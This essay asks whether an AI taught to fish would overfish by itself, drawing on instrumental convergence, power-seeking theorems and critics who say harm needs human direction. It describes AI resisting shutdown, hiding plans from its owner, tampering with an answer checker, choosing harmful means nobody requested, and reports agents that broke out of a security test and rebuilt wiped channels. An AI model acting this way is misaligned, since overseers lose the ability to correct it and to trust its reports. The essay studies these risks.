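# Would an AI that learns new skills overfish the oceans by itself, or only in human hands?

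## The question and the fishing proverb behind it

*The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) is a talk on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) that Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin gave at a private gathering in San Francisco on 9 March 2023. They had founded the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group known to many from *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary about the harm that social media does. Their talk was about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn by predicting missing words in enormous amounts of text. In it, they extended the old proverb that if you give a man a fish, he eats for a day, but if you teach him to fish, he eats for life. In their version, an AI that learns to fish goes on to teach itself four sciences, from chemistry to evolutionary theory, and will then "fish all the fish to extinction".

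The question is whether such a system would overfish the oceans by itself, or only if people who wanted the fish used it to. Some researchers expect a capable learning system to expand without being told to. Critics reply that software doesn't expand until a person directs it to. Others think the outcome depends on whether we build systems that advise or systems that act, and still others think competition ruins the fishery whether people or AI systems do the fishing.

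### What Harris and Raskin used it to show

The proverb closed a passage in which Harris and Raskin said that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, helps to make stronger versions of itself. In one of their examples, a language model can write new training material, pick out the pieces that raise its score on a test, and train on those. Another system, by their account, had made 25 per cent of the code it worked on run 2.5 times faster. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had also released Whisper, a program that transcribes videos and podcasts and so provides more text to train on.

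Right after the proverb, they discussed how badly people predict this kind of growth. They said that in 2021, professional forecasters competing for a share of $30,000 predicted that AI would reach 52 per cent accuracy on competition mathematics within four years, but it passed 50 per cent in less than one.

People were involved in all of these examples. Researchers worked out the self-training loop, and OpenAI built Whisper. In March 2023, "AI makes stronger AI" meant that engineers had found ways to use AI in their own work, which is far short of a machine improving itself without human direction.

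In the other half of their argument, Harris and Raskin said that AI strengthens every other arms race because it helps whoever is already competing, and that a handful of companies were themselves racing to put the new models into public use. In the notes to a podcast version, the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), the group complained that firms were releasing their work instead of testing it safely over time. Accordingly, Harris and Raskin proposed the modest remedy of slowing public release while letting research continue.

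Read literally, the proverb goes well beyond this. Harris and Raskin told their audience that they were "not here to talk about AGI apocalypse". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can match people at most intellectual work. They used "apocalypse" to mean a scenario in which an AI becomes smarter than humans across a broad range of tasks, begins to improve itself, and grants someone's wish in a way that nobody wanted. In their example, a person wishes to be the richest in the world, and the AI kills everyone else. They called the worry real and significant, but set it aside.

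The story of an AI that empties the ocean because someone taught it to fish is much the same. Refuting the proverb as a forecast therefore doesn't refute the talk, whose argument needed only fast-improving AI and companies in a hurry. The speakers are partly to blame for the confusion, because the only human in their sentence about AI is the teacher, who isn't mentioned after the first clause. The line is also easy to quote on its own. The blogger hwschuur, in *What happens when you teach an AI how to fish?*, put it at the end of a list of takeaways from the talk, without comment.

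### Paperclips and strawberries

The story is older than the talk. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued that a superintelligence need not have anything like human motives. He used the word for an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Such a system's sole goal might be to make as many paperclips as possible. It would then resist any attempt to change that goal, and would turn first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. In his account, a well-meaning team of programmers causes this by making a big mistake in designing the goal, which the machine then pursues competently.

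Elon Musk gave a farming version of the idea. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) reports that he told *Vanity Fair* about a mechanical strawberry picker that wipes out humanity just to maximise its production. O'Reilly's *Strawberry Fields Forever* gives a fuller version, in which the AI redesigns itself to pick better and may conclude that the best plan is to destroy civilisation and cover the whole surface of the Earth with strawberries. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang countered that this describes a Silicon Valley company.

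Fish are a stranger example than either, because a fishing AI that takes the last breeding pair has nothing left to catch, while a paperclip factory that uses up the planet at least ends with more paperclips. A system that had mastered biology could predict this. Fishing a species to extinction would still make sense for it if it valued this year's fish far more than all later ones, or if a rival would take whatever it left. A goal of catching fish, even a great many, is not enough to lead to extinction.

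### Four claims in one sentence

The proverb runs together four claims, and the evidence for one of them may be good while the evidence for another is poor.

First, the system learns subjects that nobody assigned. Harris and Raskin compared the new models to the golem, the clay figure of Jewish folklore that comes to life, because the models had developed abilities their makers had not planned. They mentioned arithmetic, answering questions in Persian and, more contentiously, research-grade chemistry.

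An AI would overfish by itself if it sought more fish than anyone asked for. Knowledge alone would not give it that aim, just as a marine biologist may know where every cod in the North Sea spawns and never want to catch one. The person or organisation that gives a system its task, and on whose behalf it acts, is called its *principal*. An AI that goes after four thousand tonnes of herring has gone beyond its principal's request if the fleet owner asked for forty, but has only obeyed if the owner asked for four thousand.

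The system must also be able to act on the sea. A *tool AI* works out an answer or a plan, such as a chart of where the herring will be on Thursday, and shows it to a person, who decides whether to act. An *agent AI* works out a plan and carries it out itself, for example by chartering boats, paying the crews and sending them to the herring. Bostrom made a similar distinction in 2003, when he warned against thinking of a superintelligence as a "mere tool", since it could take the initiative and make its own plans.

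Chatbots began on the tool side of that line. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* recounts that the first ChatGPT could converse but could not perform actions. Developers have since built agents that write code, answer email and pay bills. Paying bills is a larger step towards running a fishing fleet than it may look, because an agent that can spend money could hire boats, but it is still some way from catching fish.

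Finally, nobody stops the AI in time. This usually assumes a *fast takeoff*, a rise from roughly human ability to far greater ability in days to months, too quick for people to respond. Bostrom thought the change might take "days rather than years", because getting from present machines to human level looked much harder than getting from there to superintelligence. Harris and Raskin used "take off" for the self-improvement story that they had declined to discuss. The growth they did discuss was fast, but it ran over months and years.

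A fast takeoff is only one reason people might fail to stop the overfishing. Boats and their landings at a quay are visible, so people may see what is happening to a fish stock and let it continue because the catch is profitable. In that case, the speed of the AI hardly matters.

As a story about a machine, the proverb needs all four claims to be true, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them. If each claim had an even chance and they were independent, the probability of all four would be about 6 per cent. They are probably not independent, because a system able to master oceanography unaided would presumably also be better at hiring boats and avoiding interference, which raises the figure. The fish could go extinct without all four claims being true. If an owner wants to catch every tuna, the AI need not want more than he does, and it need not have taught itself any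 evolutionary theory.

### Three things "autonomously" can mean

Much of the disagreement over the proverb is about what "by itself", or more technically "autonomously", means. *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* points out that in robotics the term usually describes a machine that makes a decision with no human in the loop, while in ethics it means the ability to make real choices about one's own life. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* examines the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig's argument for a stricter use. He thinks most of the debate about AI wrongly assumes a system with a fixed final goal, and that only a system that can change its goals is fully autonomous.

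These distinctions tell us less than one would hope about the danger to fish. An autopilot that steers a trawler through the night is autonomous in the roboticist's sense, but that autonomy does no harm. Bostrom's paperclip machine fails Totschnig's test for autonomy because it will never change its goal, yet it consumes the planet. The source of the harm matters more, and there are three cases.

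In *harm on instruction*, a person orders the harmful act and the AI carries it out or helps. For example, a fleet owner hears that a ban on catching bluefin tuna will begin in spring and tells his AI to find and take every fish before then. The owner chose to wipe out the bluefin, whether the AI is an agent that dispatches the boats or a tool that marks the last schools on a chart.

In *harm by unrequested means*, a person sets a harmless task and the AI chooses a harmful way to do it. For example, a cannery asks an agent to keep it supplied with cheap sardines. The agent finds that the cheapest sardines come from boats that switch off their trackers and net the spawning grounds. It hires those boats, which the cannery would have forbidden.

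*Harm without a principal* is harm an AI causes while pursuing an aim that no person gave it. For example, a company might train a system to run its trawlers at a profit, and the training might leave the system with an aim nobody specified, such as landing ever more fish. When the company closes and recalls its boats, the system leases others with money it has earned and keeps fishing.

The borders are not perfectly sharp. Suppose an owner says "catch as much as you can" and the AI takes the whole stock. Read literally, the order called for this, but more likely the owner never thought about the stock. One workable test is to ask what he would have done if someone had shown him the plan beforehand. If he would have approved it, the AI did the harm on instruction, even if he deliberately avoided looking at the plan. If he would have stopped it, the AI chose means that he had not requested.

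Musk's strawberry picker is a case of harm by unrequested means, because someone set it to pick strawberries. How to classify the paperclip machine depends on the version of the story. Many people now tell it with a factory owner who orders paperclips, which makes it harm by unrequested means too. In Bostrom's own paper, the goal comes from a programming mistake and nobody may have wanted paperclips, which brings it close to harm without a principal. The same paper also describes creators who deliberately build a superintelligence to serve only themselves. Any harm they then order it to do to everyone else is harm on instruction.

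Harris and Raskin also moved between the cases, and a listener could come away from their talk with any of three different fears. The scams, blackmail and cyber weapons they listed as dangers are things people would use AI to do. In their account of social media, engineers only wanted to keep users engaged, but the recommendation software did this in ways that left people addicted and polarised, which no one had intended. The proverb, taken literally, sounds like it describes a machine that wants things for itself.

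People can therefore easily argue past each other. In Werner Herzog's film *Lo and Behold*, as Fortune (2016) reported, Musk said that the biggest risk was an AI that follows the will of the people who set its goal, rather than one that develops a will of its own. He then imagined a hedge fund that tells its AI to maximise the value of a portfolio. The AI bets against consumer companies, buys shares in arms makers, and starts a war. One viewer could accurately report that Musk sides with the sceptics, because people set the goal in his example, while another could just as accurately report that he fears an AI that acts by itself, because nobody at the fund asked for a war.

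The same happens with overfishing. Someone who says "No AI will ever decide to empty the sea; somebody has to send it" is denying that an AI would do harm without a principal. Someone who says "It could empty the sea though nobody told it to" may only be warning about the cannery's agent, which somebody did send, for sardines. Both statements can be true, and the two people may argue for a long time before they notice. They have a real disagreement only once they discuss the same case and ask, for instance, how often an agent given a modest order would choose a ruinous way to fill it.

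What anyone could usefully do also depends on the case. A heavy fine may deter the owner who wants the last bluefin, and it gives the cannery a reason to watch its agent more closely. But the trawler system's company has closed, so nobody is left to pay a fine.

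## The case that a learning system would expand by itself

Researchers who expect a capable AI to expand without instructions usually expect this because it would be good at planning, not because it would be greedy. A good planner works out what would help it reach its goal, and some things, such as money, knowledge and continued operation, help with nearly any goal. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means. If the claim is right, an AI taught to fish might study the sea and acquire boats without being told to, because both would help it catch more fish.

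### The chess robot

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, presented this argument at a conference of AI researchers in Memphis in March 2008. His example was a chess-playing robot, which hardly anyone would expect to be dangerous. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, and said he didn't care what the goal was or how engineers had built the system. A robot whose only goal is to win at chess will act to stay on, because it can't win games once someone switches it off. It also has reason to improve its own software, because a better learner plays better in every later game, and to take over other computers. If its makers try to block these changes, it will treat the block as another problem to solve. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later version of the argument, describes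 a robot that kills the roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it, since nothing in a goal made up only of chess wins counts against murder.

Ordinary chess programs don't behave like this, because they search only through chess moves and don't consider their power cables or their owners. Omohundro's argument applies only to systems that can predict how their actions will affect the wider world, including themselves. A fishing AI would come closer to this than a chess program, because it would have to deal with weather, fuel prices and coastguards to catch anything.

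In *The Basic AI Drives*, the paper behind the talk, Omohundro (2007) called these tendencies "drives" and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He thought careful design could lead to something much better.

Omohundro also had to explain why a complicated program would act as if it had one consistent goal, and he borrowed his answer from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel. Omohundro expected a system that could inspect and rewrite itself to remove such inconsistencies until it behaved like the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. This is one of the weaker steps in the argument, because removing an inconsistency takes effort and may gain very little. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, conceded that inconsistent beliefs do an agent little harm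 if it never meets a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them.

In the same paper, Bostrom stated the argument in general terms. He began with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A system could know everything about cod and place no value on their survival, so we can't rely on intelligence to make it kind. We may still be able to predict some of its behaviour, because most final goals are easier to reach for an agent that stays in existence, keeps its present goals, becomes smarter, develops better technology and gathers resources.

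Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that people fill in tax returns without any drive to do so, because the trouble they would otherwise face would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. An AI could buy trawlers for the same sort of reason, without malice, consciousness or any pleasure in owning them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later argued for the danger with Nate Soares in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), said that an AI would neither hate you nor love you, but could use your atoms for something else. An AI that overfished would be treating fish this way almost literally. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow quotes the remark in *Instrumental Divergence*, a paper in which he disputes much of the argument.

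### Why a hard task requires new learning

Omohundro and Bostrom started from a system that already has a goal and great ability. In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (2024), Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen tried to explain why people would build such a system. Both then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about advanced AI. They began with the work that people will want AI to do, meaning scientific projects on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project.

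If you ask someone for a cake without giving them a recipe, you specify the result and leave the actions to them. People have to set a task like curing cancer this way, because nobody knows the steps. They can only give an AI a description of success, such as a treatment that removes the cancer cells and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed.

The AI will then meet obstacles that nobody foresaw. Its makers could try to train in an answer to each one beforehand, but there are too many, and some are of kinds no one has met before. Barnett and Gillen argued that it takes far less computation for the system to keep aiming for the same outcome and work out a way around each obstacle as it comes up. They also thought that a system that had overcome a hundred obstacles on the way to a goal could probably overcome another of roughly the same kind. This ability makes the system useful but also hard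 to stop, because a person trying to stop it is another obstacle.

Some obstacles require a fact that nobody has discovered or a skill that nobody has invented. During the Manhattan Project, for example, scientists invented Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling to estimate quantities that are too hard to calculate directly. Barnett and Gillen expected an AI doing comparable work to choose for itself what to learn. A human who chose its lessons would have to understand both the problem and the gaps in the AI's abilities, and the research would slow to human speed. Humans could instead ask the AI what it needs to learn and train it accordingly, but if they don't understand the problem well enough to disagree, the AI is still choosing what it learns.

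This makes the proverb's jump from fishing to four sciences look less odd. Suppose a company gives an agent a trawler and a bank account and orders it to land as much cod as it can from the North Atlantic, year after year. The agent starts with the fishing grounds its crew already know. Then the water warms and the cod move. The company never told the agent to study anything, but to find the fish again it reads up on currents, temperature and what the cod are eating. It may even need some evolutionary theory if years of heavy netting have favoured fish that breed young and stay small.

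How far this argument applies to real fishing depends on what the AI is asked to do. Barnett and Gillen were writing about very hard tasks, and they accepted that an AI can be both useful and safe when doing something like writing fairly simple code. Filling a cannery's weekly order from well-known fishing grounds is closer to writing simple code than to curing cancer. Getting the largest possible catch from a changing ocean is a more open-ended problem and fits their argument better, though it is still not as hard as the Manhattan Project.

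### From knowledge to boats

Even after the agent learns where the cod are, it can catch only as many as one trawler will hold. A second trawler would bring in more, and so would the money to buy a third. Buying early is especially valuable because this year's profits pay for next year's boats. The agent also catches nothing while it is switched off, so if it predicts that the owner will halt the operation on hearing about a new plan, it has a reason to leave the plan out of its reports. It has a reason to buy rival fleets or outbid them for crews too, because they take cod that it could have landed.

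An agent told to catch "as much as you can" has no obvious point at which to stop, because 4,001 tonnes is always better than 4,000. By this argument, the agent would keep expanding its fleet, its knowledge, and its control over anyone who might interfere. Whether the best plan would empty the sea depends on how cod breed and how much weight the agent gives to later years.

The aim is still the company's, however. If the agent misleads the owner or ruins other fishermen, it does harm by means nobody requested. Most of the literature on instrumental convergence leaves open where the final goal came from, and much of it would apply to a goal someone deliberately typed in. The system would cause harm without a principal only if it also ended up with an aim that nobody gave it.

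Barnett and Gillen supported this step with an argument about training. Developers train an AI by rewarding or correcting its behaviour, but different combinations of aims and beliefs can lead to the same behaviour. They described an AI that learns to solve puzzles and finds that it could cheat by tampering with the program that checks its answers. Its trainers penalise the cheating and hope it has learned not to cheat, but it may instead have picked up a false belief, such as that cheating doesn't work. If it later finds out that cheating works, it may start again.

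The same could happen at sea. Suppose a company penalises its agent in training whenever it sends a boat into a closed spawning ground. One agent might learn to treat spawning grounds as off limits, while another might learn to believe that they contain no cod. Both would stay away, so the company couldn't tell them apart until the second agent read a survey showing cod there. Barnett and Gillen thought it exceedingly unlikely that training on behaviour would give an AI exactly the goal its designers intended. They described several other ways it could go wrong but didn't measure how often any of them occurs, so the probability of this step is still mostly a matter of judgement.

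### A theorem about keeping options open

Critics have long suspected that this argument merely projects human ambition onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the question mathematically. They traced the idea to Omohundro, Bostrom and a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and recalled Marvin Minsky's story of a machine that has to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the planet, including its people, into computing equipment.

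Turner and colleagues modeled an agent that moves between a finite number of states. A *reward function* gives each state a number, and an *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward. The researchers asked which actions are optimal for most of the reward functions an agent could have, rather than what an agent with one particular goal would do.

For example, suppose an agent has to choose between selling its fishing boat and getting more boats. If it sells, it stays idle on the quay for good (state A). If it gets more boats, it can settle permanently into fishing for cod (B), fishing for herring (C), or running a ferry service (D). Suppose also that the agent is patient enough that only the final state counts. We don't know its goal, so we draw a reward for each of the four states independently from the same distribution, such as the uniform distribution between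 0 and 1.

Each state then has the same chance of having the highest reward, which is one in four. Selling is the best choice only when that state is A, and getting more boats is the best choice when it is B, C or D:

P(selling is best) = 1/4

P(getting more boats is best) = 3/4

If one choice leads to *n* possible final states and the other leads to only one, the first is the better choice with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 99 per cent when *n* is 99. The agent gets boats for three quarters of its possible goals, even though we never gave it a liking for them, because boats give it more ways to reach a good final state.

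Turner and colleagues similarly defined the *power* of a state as, roughly, the reward an optimal agent can expect from that state onwards, averaged over all the goals it might have. After selling, the agent can get only a single random reward, which averages 1/2. After getting more boats, it can pick the highest of three, which averages 3/4. This 3/4 is an average reward, whereas the earlier 3/4 was a probability.

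The theorem doesn't require independent draws. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The highest reward goes to A in 6 of them and to B, C or D in the other 18. If an arrangement makes selling best, swapping the rewards of A and B gives one that makes more boats best, so the arrangements that favour selling can never be in the majority. Turner and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, the same argument holds whenever the long-run outcomes of one choice include a copy of those of the other.

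They also applied the result to shutdown. An agent that has been permanently switched off can't reach any other state, so for most reward functions an optimal agent avoids being switched off. In the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads only to a "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring.

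This is good evidence that a preference for keeping options open can come from the structure of a problem, without human ambition. It is much weaker evidence about any AI that a company would use, because "most reward functions" means most of the possible ways of assigning rewards, and a company doesn't choose its goal at random. If the owner gives the highest reward to an idle boat on the quay, the optimal agent sells. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but thought it might be hard to find one that doesn't encourage the agent to seek power in some harmful way.

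The theorem is also limited to optimal policies in finite worlds where the agent can see everything relevant. Training rarely produces an optimal policy for anything complicated, and an agent running a trawler couldn't see most of the fish. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory to policies that fall short of optimal by no more than a set margin. A trained system may still fall short by more than that, or may not be pursuing its training reward at all. Turner and colleagues said they had not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. They only conjectured the claim most relevant to overfishing, that very patient agents would tend to gather resources at everyone else's expense.

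Even within the model, the choice that leaves more options open isn't always better. Suppose a big port gives access to three fishing grounds, while a small harbour gives quicker access to two of them. By the paper's measure, an agent has more power at the big port (3/4) than at the harbour (2/3). But in two thirds of cases the best ground is one of the harbour's two, and the agent then does better to take the shorter route. Turner and colleagues gave an example with these same figures to show that seeking power can be a detour.

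My fishing example would also have come out differently if selling the boat had led to more final states. The money from the sale could buy a farm or a bakery. If selling led to three final states too, each choice would be best half the time. The theorem shows that options are useful, but someone still has to show that owning more boats gives an agent more options than the alternatives would.

### Useful to have, costly to get

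Gallow objected to an earlier step in the argument. He argued that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. A billion pounds would help him with most of his aims, but he won't try to become a billionaire, because he values the money less than the time it would take and he would probably fail anyway. Similarly, forty trawlers would help our agent land more cod, but the agent also has to consider the loans, the delay, and the risk that the boats will sit empty.

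To find out how much still holds given this distinction, Gallow imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia and chose her desires at random from all possible desires. He counted an option as convergent if her chance of choosing it was better than 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of options she has. This standard is generous, since with ten options an 11 per cent chance would pass. He still found no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. He did find that Sia leans towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, or give her more options later. Gallow concluded that these biases support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

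Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues more than this suggests, since both find that random goals favour having more choices later. But they interpret this finding differently. Gallow doesn't think that favouring more choices is the same as seeking power or resources in any ordinary sense, though the two may overlap in particular decisions.

Some of Gallow's results concern a single choice considered on its own, and defenders of instrumental convergence can fairly object that an agent buys a boat for what it can do with it afterwards. His work on sequences of choices does account for this, and the preference for more choices later on comes from that work. A bigger difficulty is that a fishing agent's goal isn't random. Many of Sia's possible desires have nothing to do with boats, but an agent that has to land as much cod as possible can plainly use them. Gallow's findings are therefore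 more reassuring about an unknown mind than about a fishing agent. However, he also noted that an AI trained for a task may well end up wanting to do that task rather than something random, though he set this aside for the sake of argument. If so, an agent trained to fill modest orders would probably have modest aims.

People sometimes answer Gallow's point about costs by saying that a superintelligence could get resources at very little cost. Gallow replied that this assumes we know what the agent wants, because a cost is just something an agent doesn't want. Bostrom expected the cost of resources to fall as technology improves, but he also said that an agent with good advisers may have little use for more intelligence. He gave the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its own brain. He added that an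 agent that arrives late may find that its rivals already hold everything worth having.

Philosophers also disagree about goal preservation. Gallow found some support for it, while *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that an agent can be rational about means without keeping its goals. The disagreement would matter a lot if a company changed its order from "as much cod as you can" to "as much as the stock can bear". On Bostrom's account, the agent has a reason to resist the change, because it would land less cod under the new order. If rationality doesn't require goal preservation, the agent could accept the new order without making a mistake.

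*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the more basic objection that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts don't support its alarming conclusion. For example, a second boat might raise the chance of filling an order from 99.8 to 99.9 per cent. If that counts as promoting the goal, so does almost anything, and we learn little about what the agent will do.

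### Orders that have an end

Most real orders specify a tonnage, a date and a price, rather than asking for "as much cod as you can". Gallow gave the example of an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. It has no reason to make itself smarter or hoard resources, because that would delay the milk.

Bostrom anticipated this kind of objection in a footnote about an AI that only has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, the AI can't be completely certain that it has counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification, so it could use more resources to check, and then check again. Each check gains less than the one before, but the AI keeps checking as long as it has nothing better to do and the checks have no downside for it.

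The condition about cost matters most here. Suppose an order for forty tonnes of herring is worth £40,000, and the agent is 99.9 per cent sure it has delivered. Becoming completely certain is then worth at most £40 to it. An agent that counts its spending as a loss won't charter a second ship to weigh the fish again, but one whose only goal is the forty tonnes might charter ten. A limit on the catch is therefore not quite enough to prevent expansion. The agent also has to count what it uses up, including things that don't appear on any invoice, such as the spawning grounds.

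Barnett and Gillen agreed that an AI that pursues outcomes needn't do so by any means necessary, and they didn't rule out reliable constraints. But they expected that simply forbidding the worst methods would fail against a system that is good at finding workarounds. An AI forbidden to lie, for example, can still mislead people with carefully chosen truths. An agent forbidden to fish in a closed area can buy from boats that do, unless someone thought to forbid that too. The more general rule "don't cause damage to the spawning grounds" covers both fishing and buying, but the agent must then be able to recognise damage and give it enough weight.

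Even an agent with an open-ended goal may decide that aggression isn't worth it. Shulman (2010) argues in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that an AI that could threaten humanity but might well lose has less reason to fight and more to cooperate. A fishing agent that can't be sure of evading the coastguard may do better to buy a licence. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compared AI systems to nation-states, which seek power but don't necessarily wipe out all their rivals, since they may care at least a little about the people in those states. An AI might likewise want some power, but not enough to destroy humanity for it.

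These are serious objections to the idea that an AI would kill everyone, which is the conclusion most of these philosophers had in mind. They are less reassuring about overfishing, because an agent can ruin a fishery without defeating a government or becoming superintelligent. If the quota is too high, it can do so legally.

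## The case that harm needs a human who directs the system

People set fishing quotas, and they would also have to give an AI nearly everything else it needed at sea, from a bank account to a radio. Critics of the proverb therefore say that no AI will overfish until somebody directs it to. They support this with three claims that they often don't separate, though you can accept any one and reject the other two. The first is that a machine has no ambition, because ambition comes from evolution and not from intelligence. The second is that an AI gets power only when people connect it to things that matter. The third is that responsibility belongs to builders and users, and that talk of machines acting by themselves tends to hide this.

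The dispute was under way within weeks of Harris and Raskin's talk. Chris Murphy, a US senator, wrote on Twitter that ChatGPT had learned advanced chemistry although nobody programmed it to, and that it "decided to teach itself". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that every sentence of this was incorrect. She explained in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* (2023) that the chatbot doesn't decide anything, and that its makers trained it to model the statistics of a huge body of text, including plenty about chemistry. Murphy answered that he had been using shorthand and that his critics wanted to bully politicians out of regulating technology. Mitchell found this strange, since she and many of the other critics favoured stricter rules for the companies.

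### Cleverness and ambition

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, gave the best-known version of the argument about motives in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, so the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. People confuse intelligence with motives because the two evolved together in our own species. Natural selection is a competition, and ancestors who pursued food, mates and status left more descendants than those who didn't. Nobody breeds software this way, and an engineer who builds a system to predict where the cod will be has no reason to make it want the cod for itself.

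In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador expected AI systems to have no survival instinct unless somebody built one in. Animals have the instinct because those without it died out, and AI systems have no such history.

Mitchell has since applied the point to language models. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, she points out that a language model receives information from its trainers instead of looking for it as people do. The model has no body, no sense of self, and no self-generated desires.

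A system that understood the sea perfectly would still need other abilities to damage it. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, objects that they define intelligence as both predicting and steering the world, which makes intelligence dangerous by definition. Google Maps can predict how long a drive will take, but it can't drive the car. Steering also requires feedback, memory, a means of acting, and lasting goals.

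The review also claims that the parts of AI agents that set goals and make plans are conventional, hand-written software. This describes present systems poorly. Developers now train models on long tasks by rewarding success (reinforcement learning), so the models learn much of the planning too. That weakens the argument from evolution, because natural selection is not the only process that can favour persistence. Training that rewards finishing a task will favour systems that keep going when they meet obstacles.

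There is some evidence that AI agents can learn harmful behaviour in training, even though they have no ancestors that competed for mates. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* (2026), the agents had learned to coordinate and to hack during earlier training. OpenAI then wiped their communication channels, but training had reinforced the behaviour and the agents rebuilt them.

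Pinker's premise that goals don't come from intelligence is close to the orthogonality thesis, on which Bostrom based his warning. They disagree about instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep itself running, even if it has no survival instinct. Stuart Russell made this point in reply to LeCun in a public Facebook exchange in 2019. He gave the example of a robot ordered to fetch coffee, which has a reason to stay on because it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

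LeCun thought an AI could cause this kind of harm only if people were clever enough to build it and foolish enough to give it an idiotic goal without safeguards. Pinker had said much the same about the story of an AI that takes over the planet's factories to make paperclips. He argued that a machine able to do that would surely be able to work out what its owners meant.

The agent would probably understand what the cannery meant, but it might not act on that understanding. It may hire boats to net the spawning grounds while knowing that the cannery would object. Whether that knowledge changes what it does depends on how much weight its training gave to the cannery's unstated wishes, and by Pinker's own account intelligence doesn't determine a system's goals. The argument about motives is therefore much weaker against an agent filling an order than against a machine that wants fish for itself.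 LeCun's point about safeguards is a better reply to the cannery problem, but it depends on what engineers and companies will do, not on anything the machine lacks.

### What people connect it to

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the fullest account of what companies will do. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything, but over decades and through the decisions of people and organisations.

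Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. In the usual story of disaster, growing capability gives AI systems more power, and people lose control of them. Researchers who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on making powerful systems behave well. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining that power. For example, a very capable fishing agent couldn't hire boats if it had no authority to spend money.

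Narayanan and Kapoor listed many ways to do this, including audits, live monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a set threshold, and the security rule of *least privilege*, which gives a system only the access its task requires. A fleet owner could let an agent read sonar data and fish prices, cap its fuel spending, sign all charters himself, and have the whole operation stop when landings reach the quota. Holden Karnofsky's older proposal to build AI that only advises people would go further and give it no means of acting. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't think a person should approve every action, because that person either starts approving actions without checking them or loses business to a less careful competitor.

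They also expected organisations to hand over power slowly. Electricity barely affected productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work. The game program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars needed two decades of a similar feedback loop because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. Yascha Mounk, interviewing Narayanan for Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), recalled a 2017 meeting where someone now famous in Silicon Valley pointed at a green field and said robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months.

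On this view, handing over control slowly also protects us from the paperclip machine. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined a robot that someone sends to the shop for paperclips "as quickly as possible". If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, and nobody would give a system like that control of anything larger. They called catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They compared it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

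The robot is an easy case, though, because everyone can see it steal. When the cannery's agent buys sardines from boats with their trackers off, the fish arrive in the same crates as any others and cost less. To the cannery, the agent has passed its trial and earned a bigger budget. Testing a system on small jobs screens out the failures that the tester notices and loses money on, but the cannery may neither notice a depleted spawning ground nor lose money from it.

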